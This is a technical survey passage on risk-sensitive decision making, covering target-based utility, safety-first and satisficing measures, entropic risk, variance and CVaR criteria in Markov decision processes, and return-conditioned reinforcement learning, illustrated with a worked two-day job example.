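Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, prove the converse for increasing, continuous utility functions on a bounded range of payoffs. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how it ranks lotteries, so one can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled function has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, so some random target has that distribution. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to decisions in which the probabilities are the agent's own judgements.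 Nobody can tell from choices alone whether a person is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

In the two-day job, let the target be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 16. Then U(x) = x/16, so the probability of meeting the target is the mean return divided by 16. The agent is risk-neutral and always gambles, which gives it a probability of 8/16. Other targets lead to other policies:

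| Target | After earning 0 | After earning 6 | Probability of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 7 | gamble | work steadily | 0.75 |
| uniform from 5 to 9 | gamble | work steadily | 0.75 |
| uniform from 0 to 16 | gamble | gamble | 0.50 |
| the lower of two independent draws from 0 to 16 | work steadily | work steadily | 0.65 |

In the last row, low targets are more likely than high ones, which makes the utility function concave and the agent risk-averse. If the target is most likely to be near the agent's current wealth, the function is S-shaped, so the agent avoids risk when facing gains and seeks it when facing losses. Kahneman and Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose.

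It is less clear that people have such targets in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the random target could be what a person would get by choosing none of the lotteries, an imperfectly known threshold for ruin, or a standard of what is fair to expect. They admit that they find none of these interpretations completely convincing. Every suitable utility function has a matching target, so someone's risk aversion is not evidence for any of these interpretations.

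The equivalence is still useful in practice because it may be easier to ask someone how likely an amount is to be enough than to ask for its utility. *Utility-Probability Duality* also converts a utility function into a single target, called the aspiration equivalent, for a given lottery. The lottery's probability of exceeding this target equals its expected utility. In one example, three managers set targets for a fund that will earn between $0 and $10 million, with a mean of $2 million. The least risk-averse manager sets the highest target, $2 million, and has the lowest probability of reaching it, about 44%.

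### When the target depends on the outcome

Suppose the agent with the two-day job owes 4 if day one paid 0 and 10 if day one paid 6. It can always cover the debt by working steadily on day two. If the debt were instead 4 or 10 with equal probability, independently of day one, no policy would cover it with probability above 0.75. The debt has the same distribution in both cases, so no utility function of the return alone can distinguish them. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) notes that target-based choice is more general than expected utility for this reason.

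Bordley and LiCalzi show that a change of units can sometimes restore independence. A worker who needs a certain standard of living has a target in money that rises with inflation, but can measure both wages and target in constant prices. They also consider people who raise their targets when they have good prospects. If the adjusted target is aX + (1 − a)T, with a below 1, then

X ≥ aX + (1 − a)T exactly when X ≥ T,

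so the adjustment makes no difference to the probability of success.

The target interpretation has another problem when there are several criteria. If a job is good enough when either the pay or the free time is adequate, adequate pay adds a lot to a job with too little free time but nothing to one with plenty. The probability of meeting a random target on *both* criteria cannot behave like this, because more free time can only increase the effect of better pay on that probability. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* concludes that the target interpretation works for a single criterion but needs caution with several.

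### Bold when behind, cautious when ahead

With a fixed target of 7, the agent in the two-day job gambles after earning 0 and works steadily after earning 6, even though its preferences are the same in both cases. It loses nothing by gambling after earning 0, because outcomes of 0 and 4 both miss the target. After earning 6, steady work guarantees that it meets the target, so gambling cannot improve its chance of success.

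Dubins and Savage analysed this behaviour in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). A gambler has $500, needs $1,000, and can place even-money bets that win with probability 18/38, as on red in American roulette. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy has a higher probability of reaching the target when the odds are unfavourable.

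The house edge explains why. Each dollar staked loses 2/38 of a dollar on average. If the gambler plays until reaching $1,000 or losing everything, the expected final wealth is $1,000 times the probability of success, so

probability of success = (500 − 2/38 × expected total stakes) / 1,000.

A single bet of $500 succeeds with probability 0.47. Betting $50 at a time succeeds with probability only 0.26, because the gambler stakes about $4,600 on average before finishing. If the odds favoured the gambler, many small bets would be better than one large one. Whether a gambler who is behind a target should bet boldly therefore depends on the odds and on how much time is left.

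Behavioural ecologists found a similar rule in models of foraging. A small bird in winter needs to store energy R by dusk to survive the night. If its reserves at dusk are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, its probability of survival increases with (m − R)/σ. The bird should therefore choose less variable food if m is above R and more variable food if m is below R. Stephens derived this rule in 1981. A year earlier, Caraco and colleagues had reported that yellow-eyed juncos switched from constant to variable food supplies when they could not expect to meet their energy needs. Later experiments with other animals have given the rule mixed support.

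The size of a shortfall doesn't matter to a bird that any shortfall would kill, but it usually matters to an investor. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes maximising the probability of a fixed target as "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". Money received in outcomes that miss the target doesn't raise the probability of success, so an investor with this objective gives it up to reach the target in more outcomes.

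### Safety first

In 1952, A. D. Roy proposed that investors should put safety first, by minimising the probability that their return falls below some disastrous level d. With a known distribution, this is the same as maximising a threshold probability. Roy considered investors who know only the mean m and standard deviation σ of each option. For d below the mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(X ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)²,

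so he recommended the option with the highest ratio (m − d)/σ, the same ratio as for the bird. If returns are normally distributed, this minimises the probability of disaster exactly. The returns in the two-day job are far from normal, and the rule performs badly there:

| After earning 0 | After earning 6 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio for d = 3 | Ratio for d = 7 | Probability of at least 7 |
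|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work steadily | rest | 5 | 1 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| work steadily | work steadily | 7 | 3 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| gamble | work steadily | 7.5 | 4.3 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| gamble | gamble | 8 | 5.8 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

For d = 7, always gambling has the highest ratio, even though it falls short half the time and another policy falls short only a quarter of the time. For d = 3, resting after a 6 has the highest ratio. Working steadily would be just as safe and yield 4 more, but its ratio is lower because the standard deviation penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it.

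### A bonus for success

Even when an investor knows the whole distribution, safety first still ignores how far the return falls short. In *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* (2008), Diecidue and van de Ven add the probabilities of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility:

score = E[u(X)] + μ P(X ≥ target) − λ P(X < target).

The two probabilities sum to 1, so only μ + λ affects the ranking. The model is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps by μ + λ at the target.

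If u(x) = x and the target is 7, the jump plays the same role as the bonus used to find the best chance-constrained policy. If the jump exceeds 2, the agent therefore switches to steady work after earning 6. When the target is out of reach, as it is for an agent that needs 12 and has earned 0, the agent still gambles because gambling earns the most on average. A pure step function would leave it indifferent.

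The jump remains a weakness when the target is only approximate. With a jump of 3, the agent would give up almost 3 units of pay to move from 6.99 to 7. That may be right for a mortgage payment but not for a sales target rounded to the nearest thousand. Bakó and Neszveda (2024) combine aspiration levels with expected utility to address the negative relation between risk and return, a puzzle in finance that is hard to explain if all investors are uniformly risk-averse.

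### The strictest test a choice can pass

Brown and Sim take a different approach in *Satisficing measures for analysis of risky positions* (2007). They score a risky payoff by how well it meets a target τ. According to Huang (2018), in *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking*, a satisficing measure must meet four conditions:

- A payoff that always reaches τ gets the highest possible score.
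- A payoff that never reaches τ gets 0.
- A payoff that is at least as good in every case never gets a lower score.
- As a small sure gain shrinks to zero, the score approaches the score without it.

The threshold probability P(X ≥ τ) meets all four. The strict version, P(X > τ), fails the first because a payoff that always equals τ would get 0.

One can build other satisficing measures from a series of tests, each stricter than the last. A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, and each test applies such a measure to the surplus X − τ. The score is the level k of the strictest test the surplus passes. For the threshold probability, the test at level k requires X to reach τ with probability at least k. CVaR here means the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes, and a measure based on it requires the worst fraction 1 − k to average at least τ. This test only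 requires the overall mean to reach the target at k = 0, but it requires nearly every outcome to reach it as k approaches 1.

With a target of 7 in the two-day job, the policy that gambles after a 0 and works steadily after a 6 returns 0 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise. The worst 83.3% of its outcomes average exactly 7, so its CVaR score is 0.167. Always gambling scores 0.111, and always working steadily scores 0 because its mean is exactly 7.

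Unlike the threshold probability, this score depends on how far returns fall short of the target or exceed it. If every return of 0 became 6, the probability of reaching 7 would still be 0.75, but the CVaR score would rise from 0.167 to 0.667. If the return of 10 became 100 instead, the score would rise to 0.731. A large prize can therefore compensate for a complete failure, which may be unacceptable to someone who needs 7 to keep a house.

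The score can also be read as a margin for error in the assumed probabilities. With a score of 0.167, the mean stays at or above 7 as long as no outcome's true probability is more than 1.2 times its assumed probability. In the worst case for the example, zeros occur 30% of the time instead of 25%, and the mean is 0.7 × 10 = 7. For always gambling, the factor is only 1.125.

### Diversification

In *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2015) define a preference for diversification as preferring a combination of equally ranked options to each option alone. Under expected utility, this is the same as risk aversion, but the two can differ in other models.

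The threshold probability can penalise diversification. Suppose two independent investments each return 10 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. An investor who puts everything into one reaches a target of 7 with probability 0.75. Splitting the money equally lowers this probability to 0.56, because both investments must then succeed. The CVaR score is 0.167 whether or not the money is split. With a target of 4, splitting raises the CVaR score from 0.58 to 0.69.

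Brown and Sim identify a class of satisficing measures that reward diversification in this sense, and show that finding the best portfolio under these measures is tractable. For a fixed k, checking whether some portfolio passes the test is a convex problem, and a planner can find the highest k by repeatedly halving the range. Maximising a portfolio's threshold probability is a much harder combinatorial problem. Brown and Sim report promising results on real portfolio data, with a competing benchmark as the target. Huang extends the approach to unknown distributions and studies how fast a ranking estimated from samples approaches the true one.

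These results concern a single choice of how to divide money. In a sequential problem, the planner must also decide how to react to earlier rewards, and optimizing the CVaR of the whole return requires its own methods.

### Targets that are out of reach

The CVaR score can't distinguish between policies whose mean payoffs are below the target. With a target of 12 in the two-day job, every policy scores 0, although always gambling has a 1/4 chance of reaching it and always resting has none. Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2009), in *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory*, therefore let a person be risk-averse or risk-seeking, depending on where the payoff lies relative to the target.

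Their later paper, *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures* (2012), covers a wider class of preferences, which favour diversification except among options the person strongly dislikes. There, the person may prefer to concentrate the risk. The score of an option X is the highest level k such that

ρₖ(X − τ(k)) ≤ 0,

where ρₖ is the risk measure for level k, a value of 0 or less means that the risk is acceptable, and τ(k) is the target for that level. If the target is the same at every level, this is a satisficing measure. If the risk measure is the same at every level and τ(k) = k, the score is the highest target that X can meet under a single test. When that test concerns the mean, the score is simply E[X].

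For hopeless targets, one could reverse the CVaR test and find the largest fraction of outcomes, counting from the best, whose average is at least τ. With a target of 12, this fraction is 58% for always gambling and 42% for working steadily after a 0 and gambling after a 6. The first policy now ranks higher, although both reach 12 with probability 1/4.

This flexibility makes the preferences harder to specify, because a designer must choose a family of targets and risk measures. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) shows how to convert between such families and functions that score the options directly. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) estimates a scoring function from a person's choices between pairs of options. Its estimate gives each option the lowest score consistent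 with those choices and with general assumptions, such as a preference for diversification. If the comparisons involve J options, the method solves at most about J² linear programs, whereas a standard formulation may need a number exponential in J².

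## Exponential utility, variance and tail averages

A planner can also score the whole distribution of the return without setting a target. Research on risk-sensitive decision processes mostly uses three such scores. Entropic risk averages the return through an exponential function, mean-variance criteria weigh the return's mean against its variance, and CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. Entropic risk is about as easy to plan for as the mean, but exact planning for the other two is hard.

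The scores also disagree about what to do, as four of the nine policies for the two-day job show:

| After earning 0 | After earning 6 | Mean | Variance | Entropic risk, β = −0.05 | Entropic risk, β = −0.1 | CVaR at 1/2 | CVaR at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | gamble | 8 | 34 | 7.16 | 6.36 | 3 | 0 |
| work steadily | work steadily | 7 | 9 | 6.78 | 6.56 | 4 | 4 |
| gamble | work steadily | 7.5 | 18.75 | 6.99 | 6.43 | 5 | 0 |
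| work steadily | rest | 5 | 1 | 4.98 | 4.95 | 4 | 4 |

### Entropic risk

The entropic risk of a return is

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)].

When β is negative, exp(β × return) is largest for the lowest returns, so bad outcomes dominate the average and the agent is risk-averse. As β falls towards minus infinity, the entropic risk approaches the lowest possible return. As β approaches 0, it approaches the mean, and a positive β makes the agent risk-seeking. Howard and Matheson brought this criterion to decision processes in 1972. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, their paper was the first in the field and gave it the name "risk-sensitive". For small β, the entropic risk is roughly

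mean + (β/2) × variance,

so a slightly risk-averse agent subtracts a small multiple of the variance.

Entropic risk has its own Bellman equation because an exponential turns sums into products. Fix a policy and let V(s) be the entropic risk of the return G from state s onwards. With r the next reward, s′ the next state and G′ the return from s′,

exp(βV(s)) = E[exp(βG) | s] = E[exp(βr) exp(βG′) | s] = E[exp(β(r + V(s′))) | s].

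The last step uses the Markov property. Given r and s′, the average of exp(βG′) is exp(βV(s′)), whatever happened earlier. Taking logarithms and choosing the best action gives

V(s) = max over a of (1/β) log Σ p(s′, r | s, a) exp(β(r + V(s′))).

A planner can optimize exponential utility with one backward pass over the original states, just as it can for the mean. If the agent has already collected reward c, the factor exp(βc) multiplies the average for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

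On day two of the job, steady work has an entropic risk of 4 for every β, because its pay is certain. The gamble has an entropic risk of (1/β) log(½ exp(10β) + ½), which is 4.38 for β = −0.05 and 3.80 for β = −0.1. The two options are equally good at about β = −0.082. The agent always gambles above this value and always works steadily below it, and it does not gain by reacting to day one's pay for any β. The variance approximation puts the switch at β = −0.08, where the gamble's mean of 5 minus 0.04 times its variance of 25 equals 4.

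Entropic risk can also be interpreted as caution about the model. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a family of scores, including entropic risk and CVaR, that equal the minimum, over alternative probabilities, of the mean plus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. For entropic risk, the penalty is the relative entropy between the two distributions divided by |β|. With β = −0.1, the minimum occurs when the gamble's chance of paying 10 falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. The mean is then 2.69 and the penalty is 1.11, which add up to the gamble's score of 3.80.

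### Why no other criterion has this recursion

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, consider processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and criteria that vary continuously with the return distribution. They prove that backward recursion on the original states is guaranteed to find the best policy only for entropic risk, which includes the mean as the case β = 0, and for criteria that rank policies the same way. This remains true even if the recursion stores the full distribution of the return from each state instead of a single number.

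The proof starts from two conditions that a criterion must meet for the recursion to work:

- **Independence.** If lottery A is better than lottery B, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not reverse the ranking. The recursion needs this because it picks an action in one state without considering the other states that chance might have led to.
- **Translation.** If A is better than B, adding the same sure amount to both must not reverse the ranking. The recursion needs this because it ignores the reward that the agent has already banked.

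CVaR fails the independence condition in the two-day job. After the agent has earned 0, the worst half of outcomes averages 4 for steady work and 0 for the gamble, so steady work is better. If each option is mixed with an equal chance of a return of 10, which the agent gets by earning 6 and then working, the average is still 4 for steady work but rises to 5 for the gamble, so the gamble is now better. The probability of reaching 7 satisfies independence but fails translation, since the gamble is better when the agent has earned nothing and worse when it has earned 6.

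By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous criterion that satisfies independence ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function f. It remains to find the functions that also satisfy translation. Take a coin toss between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good. The two must remain equally good after adding any amount x to both, so

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x.

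Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = k f′(x) for some constant k. If k is 0, f is a straight line and the criterion is the mean. Otherwise f is an exponential function, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, and the criterion is entropic risk. In economic terms, the agent's risk aversion must not depend on its wealth.

Threshold probabilities and quantiles can jump after a tiny change in the returns, so the theorem, which assumes continuity, does not cover them. They still fail one of the two conditions, which is enough to rule out the recursion. A planner can still add the running total to the state, as Ávila Pires and colleagues do to optimise a wide range of return-distribution objectives.

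### Discounting and a 2026 learning result

Discounting breaks the recursion for entropic risk too. Suppose that γ is 0.5, β is −0.2, and the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 10 or 0. If the payment arrives one step after the start, discounting reduces the sure payment to 2 and the gamble to 5 or 0. The gamble's entropic risk is 1.90, so the agent takes the sure payment. If the payment arrives two steps after the start, the sure payment is worth 1 and the gamble 2.5 or 0. The gamble's entropic risk is then 1.10, so the agent takes the gamble. An exponential function is almost straight over a short range, so the agent becomes less averse to risk as discounting shrinks the stakes.

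The best action therefore depends on how many steps have passed. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 how to plan for this, in effect by replacing β with βγᵗ at step t. The resulting policy changes over time, so it is awkward to use in processes that never end.

Porteus proposed a different criterion in 1975. At each step, the agent takes the entropic risk of the next state's value, multiplies it by γ and adds the current reward, using the same risk parameter throughout. With a parameter of −0.1, the gamble scores 0.5 × 3.80 = 1.90 one step ahead, as before. Two steps ahead it scores 0.25 × 3.80 = 0.95, which is less than the sure 1. The agent now makes the same choice in both cases, so its policy doesn't need to depend on time.

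Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, turn Porteus's recursion into Q-learning algorithms. The difficulty is that the recursion takes the logarithm of an average, and one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average but not of its logarithm. Their first algorithm keeps a separate estimate of the average and updates it faster than the Q-values. The second learns the exponentials directly and takes the logarithm only at the end. They prove that both algorithms converge with probability 1, and they bound the speed of convergence for the first, but for the second only when there is a single number to learn.

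They illustrate the criterion with an agent that can either stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk for a reward of 1 per step. Each time it takes the risk, it has a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises the mean keeps taking the risk, which is worth about 0.92. Under their criterion with a risk parameter of 0.1, taking the risk once is worth −47.6, so the agent stays safe.

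Thoppe and colleagues also claim that the learned policy maximises the expected exponential utility of the discounted return among all policies that ignore time. The delayed gamble is a counterexample. For an agent that starts two steps before the payment, gambling has the higher exponential utility, but the recursion selects the sure payment. The two criteria agree only in special cases, such as when the return after the next step is no longer random. The convergence proofs concern the recursion, so it is more accurate to say that the algorithms learn Porteus's criterion.

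### Variance

Variance matters when outcomes need to be consistent. For example, a manufacturer coating components may want to deposit as much as possible while keeping the components similar. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) ask whether some policy achieves a return with mean at least λ and variance at most v.

It is easy to compute the variance of a fixed Markov policy. Let m(s) be the mean of the return from state s, and q(s) the mean of its square. Then

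q(s) = E[r² + 2r m(s′) + q(s′) | s],

so one backward pass gives both quantities, and the variance is q − m² at the start. The difficulty lies in choosing the policy. The variance subtracts the square of the overall mean, which depends on what the agent would do in every other state. After earning 0 in the two-day job, resting gives a lower variance than gambling if the agent would rest after a 6 (9 against 12.75), but a higher one if it would work steadily after a 6 (25 against 18.75).

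Memory helps because the agent can use later rewards to offset earlier ones. In an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1 and has no variance. If it cannot remember the first reward, the variance of its total is at least 1/4.

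The same effect can make an agent give up reward after good luck. In the two-day job, an agent without memory cannot get the variance below 9. An agent with memory can reduce it to 1, the lowest of any policy, by working after a 0 and resting after a 6, but resting means giving up a sure payment of 4. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent may even seek losses after unexpectedly large gains.

Randomising helps for the same reason as under a chance constraint. Suppose the variance in the two-day job may be at most 15. Always gambling after a 0 would exceed this limit, with a variance of 18.75. The best deterministic policy is to work steadily every time, which averages 7. If the agent gambles with probability 0.6 after a 0, and otherwise works steadily, it averages 7.3 with a variance of 14.91.

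An agent restricted to deterministic policies can benefit from remembering events that have no effect on rewards, because it can use them as a source of randomness. If it can randomise, it needs only the current state, the time and the running total of rewards.

#### Proofs of hardness

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is NP-hard by reducing to it the question of whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In their construction, the episode ends immediately with probability 1/2, for a return of 0. Otherwise the agent goes through the numbers one at a time and chooses a reward of r or −r for each number r. The variance can be zero only if these rewards also add up to 0. This is possible with 5, 3 and 2, because 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, but not with 5, 3 and 1. The proof applies whether or not the agent may remember the past or randomise.

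For agents that ignore the running total, the problem is hard even if every reward is 1, 0 or −1. The proof uses a list of conditions such as "x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true", and asks whether some choice of true and false values meets all of them. Deciding this is a standard NP-complete problem. In the corresponding process:

1. Chance selects one of the conditions, or ends the episode with a return of 0.
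2. The agent picks one part of the condition, and receives 1 if that part requires its variable to be true and −1 if it requires it to be false.
3. The agent moves to a state for that variable, where it chooses a final reward of 1 or −1.

The variance is zero only if the final reward always cancels the earlier one. An agent without memory must act the same way each time it reaches a given variable, whichever condition it came from. It can therefore cancel every earlier reward only if its actions assign the variables true or false values that meet all the conditions.

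An agent that remembered its first reward could choose the opposite one, so forbidding memory makes planning harder in this example. It also rules out a pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P equals NP, because the numbers are as small as possible.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give pseudo-polynomial exact and approximate algorithms that add the running total of rewards to the state. In this enlarged process, the mean return and the mean squared return are both ordinary expected totals. For a given mean, minimising the variance is the same as minimising the mean squared return, which a planner can do with a linear program over state-action frequencies.

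### The average over the worst outcomes

CVaR at level α, also called average value-at-risk or expected shortfall, is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the mean over all outcomes, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, turn the problem of optimising it into a series of ordinary planning problems. They start from a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, which for returns reads

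CVaR = max over s of { s − (1/α) × E[max(s − return, 0)] }.

The expectation is the average shortfall below a level s, and the best s is the α-quantile of the return. A planner can choose both the policy and s, so it can search over s in an outer loop and, for each s, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall.

The inner problem has a fixed target, s, so the planner can add the remaining target to the state and use backward induction, as when maximizing the probability of meeting a target. Here the penalty at the end is the size of the shortfall, and a deterministic policy is again enough.

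The α-quantile is always one of the possible returns, so in the two-day job the outer search has only five levels to try:

| Level s | After earning 0 | After earning 6 | Smallest average shortfall | Score for α = 1/2 | Score for α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any action | any action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | work steadily | any action | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | work steadily | any action | 1 | 4 | 2 |
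| 10 | gamble | work steadily | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | gamble | gamble | 8 | 0 | −16 |

For α = 1/2, the best level is 10 and the highest CVaR is 5. The agent gambles after a bad day and works steadily after a good one, which also maximises the probability of reaching 7. For α = 1/4, the best level and the highest CVaR are both 4. The agent can achieve this CVaR by always working steadily, or by working steadily after a 0 and resting after a 6, because CVaR ignores outcomes above the worst quarter. A planner therefore needs a second criterion, such as the mean, to choose working over resting after a good day.

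The outer search has to cover the whole range of levels because the score can have several peaks. For α = 0.45, the score is 4 at s = 4, falls to 3.56 at s = 8 and rises to 4.44 at s = 10. A search that moved uphill from a low level would stop at s = 4 and miss the higher score at s = 10.

#### How hard CVaR is

With whole-number rewards and a fixed number of steps, this method is pseudo-polynomial, since both the levels and the remaining targets are sums of rewards. A much faster exact method is unlikely, because two exact CVaR values are enough to find the Kth-smallest subset sum for any K, and so to answer the question that Haase and Kiefer proved PP-complete. In the earlier example, independent payments of 2, 3 and 7 are each received with probability 1/2, so the eight equally likely totals are 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 12. The worst three sum to 5, which is 3 times the CVaR at 3/8, and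 the worst two sum to 2, which is 2 times the CVaR at 2/8. The difference, 3, is the third-smallest total. As with threshold probabilities, simulation can still estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy.

Another way to approximate it is to store N equally likely values for each state instead of the full return distribution, and update them backwards from the last step. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade show that the error in CVaR is then at most H²D/(2Nα), where H is the number of steps and D is the range of a single reward. In a test with 70 steps, the error grew roughly with the square of the number of steps but stayed well below the bound.

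#### Changing one's mind

An agent that plans for CVaR may want to abandon its plan halfway through. At the start of the two-day job, the best plan for α = 1/2 is to gamble after earning 0. But if the agent earns 0 and then recalculates the CVaR of its total return, gambling scores 0 and steady work scores 4. An agent that recalculates like this always works steadily, so its CVaR calculated from the start is 4 instead of 5.

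Bäuerle and Ott solve this by fixing the level s at the start instead of the fraction α. The agent then minimises its average shortfall below 10. After earning 0 it still needs 10, so gambling leaves an average shortfall of 5 and steady work leaves 6. The plan remains optimal because the agent has updated its target.

A common shortcut instead applies the risk measure again at every step. This nested version has a simple backward recursion on the original states. In the two-day job, however, it selects steady work every time, so it does not optimise the CVaR of the return.

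### From entropic risk back to targets

Entropic risk is easy to optimise but hard to use, because few people know what β they want and the right value depends on the units. If the job paid in a currency worth a tenth as much, every amount would be ten times larger, and the β at which the preferred choice switches from gambling to steady work would move from −0.082 to −0.0082. It is much easier to state a target or the fraction of bad outcomes that matters.

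Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, connect the two through Chernoff's bound. For any β below 0,

P(return ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(β × (return − T))].

The bound holds because the exponential is at least 1 whenever the return is at most T, and positive otherwise. For a fixed β, the policy with the highest entropic risk minimises the right-hand side. A planner can therefore find that policy for each β and keep the one with the lowest bound. A similar argument gives a lower bound on CVaR.

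The bound can be very loose. In the two-day job, missing a target of 7 means ending with 6 or less. The lowest bound on the probability of missing is about 0.942, for always gambling with β near −0.06. The bound for always working steadily is about 0.945. Both policies actually miss the target half the time.

Marthe and colleagues therefore use the bound only as motivation. They compute every policy that is optimal for some β, a set they call the optimality front, and evaluate the actual objective for each one. The planner then picks the best policy on the front for the chosen target or fraction. In the two-day job, the risk-averse part of the front contains two policies, always gambling and always working steadily.

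#### Finding the front

As β varies, the best policy changes only at a finite number of breakpoints. In a process with randomly generated rewards and probabilities, the action almost always changes in only one state at one step at each breakpoint.

Marthe and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far β can move before the best action changes, so the planner doesn't have to try a fine grid of values, most of which would give the same policy. If the best action's mean exceeds the next best by Δ, and rewards span a range D, the action remains the best from β = 0 down to at least −8Δ/D². On day two of the job, Δ is 1 and D is 10, so the planner can jump from 0 to −0.08, just short of the breakpoint at −0.082.

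Away from 0, the safe step is proportional to β and to the current gap between the two best actions. The steps therefore become tiny near a breakpoint, so the algorithm switches to a fixed minimum step until the best action changes. It applies this search to each state in turn, working backwards from the last time step and storing the return distributions. In one test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations of entropic risk than a grid of the same accuracy.

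#### The inventory experiment

They tested the method on a shop that can hold ten units of one product and orders stock over ten periods. Demand in each period is random, with a mean of five units. Each sale brings in 4, holding a unit costs 1, and each order costs 3 plus 2 per unit. The front contained 20 policies.

The table gives the probability that the total profit ends at or below a threshold, as failures per million episodes. The thresholds are fractions of the highest achievable mean profit:

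| Method | One quarter | One third | One half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 12.6 | 84.0 | 3,260 |
| Policy with the lowest Chernoff bound | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Policy with the highest mean | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Nested threshold probability | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
| True optimum, using the profit so far | 0.629 | 8.22 | 785 |

At the lowest threshold, the best policy on the front fails about one-ninth as often as the policy with the highest mean. At the highest threshold, the difference is less than a factor of two. Choosing a policy from the front by its true probability of failure also works better than choosing by the bound, especially when failures are rare. The nested method performs worst at every threshold, and at the highest one its policy always fails.

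The true optimum fails about 20 times less often than the front at the lowest threshold and 4 times less often at the highest, mainly because its orders can depend on the profit earned so far. The orders of every policy on the front depend only on the stock and the period. Profits vary a lot from one period to the next, so two shops with the same stock in the same period can be at very different distances from the threshold. The best order for a shop that is almost safe may be wrong for one that is far behind, but a policy on the front places the same order for both.

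The two-day job is a small example of the same gap. Both policies on the front miss a target of 7 half the time, while the best policy with memory misses it a quarter of the time. That policy is not optimal for any β, so a finer search over β would not close the gap. The best CVaR at 1/2 on the front is 4, compared with a true optimum of 5, while at 1/4 both values are 4.

In the inventory problem, the front also gave slightly better tail averages than the alternatives without memory. Its CVaR at 5% was 32.5, against 31.5 for the policy with the highest mean and 30.0 for the nested method. Marthe and colleagues report that the gap to the true optimum can become insignificant when rewards are rare, as in a second test where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. An agent that receives almost nothing until the end has little accumulated reward to remember.

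The front is most useful when rewards take so many values that a table of running totals would be too large. Chernoff's bound also tends to be tighter in such problems. The inventory problem was small enough to compute the true optimum for comparison, so it does not show how large the gap becomes when the front is the only practical option. The method also requires a known model, and Marthe and colleagues leave extending it to learning for future work.

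## Agents that take the target as an input

The recursion for threshold probabilities finds the best action for every remaining target, so a planner can change the target without solving the problem again. A neural network can offer the same flexibility if it takes the state and the target as inputs. Designers can train the network to imitate recorded episodes that achieved the target return, or train it to predict the distribution of the return and then choose actions that bring the return close to the target.

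### Imitating episodes with the requested return

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed Upside-Down RL, in which a network takes a desired return as input and predicts an action, rather than predicting rewards from actions. The network learned from new episodes as the agent collected them. In 2021, Decision Transformer applied the idea to a fixed set of recorded episodes, using a transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

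Training starts by labelling every step of every recorded episode with its return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. The network sees the recent states, actions and labels, and learns to predict the next recorded action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the trained network then controls an agent:

1. The user sets a target return.
2. The network predicts an action from the recent history and the remaining target, and the agent takes it.
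3. The agent subtracts the reward it receives from the target, and returns to step 2.

The third step is the same as Dumas's hard update. *RvS* (2021) places many methods of this kind in a common framework. Its own version uses a small network whose only inputs are the current state and the desired return. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this network matches Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks, so the transformer seems to matter little.

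Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what a perfect network would learn from unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, when asked for a return-to-go of g in state s, it chooses action a with probability

β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

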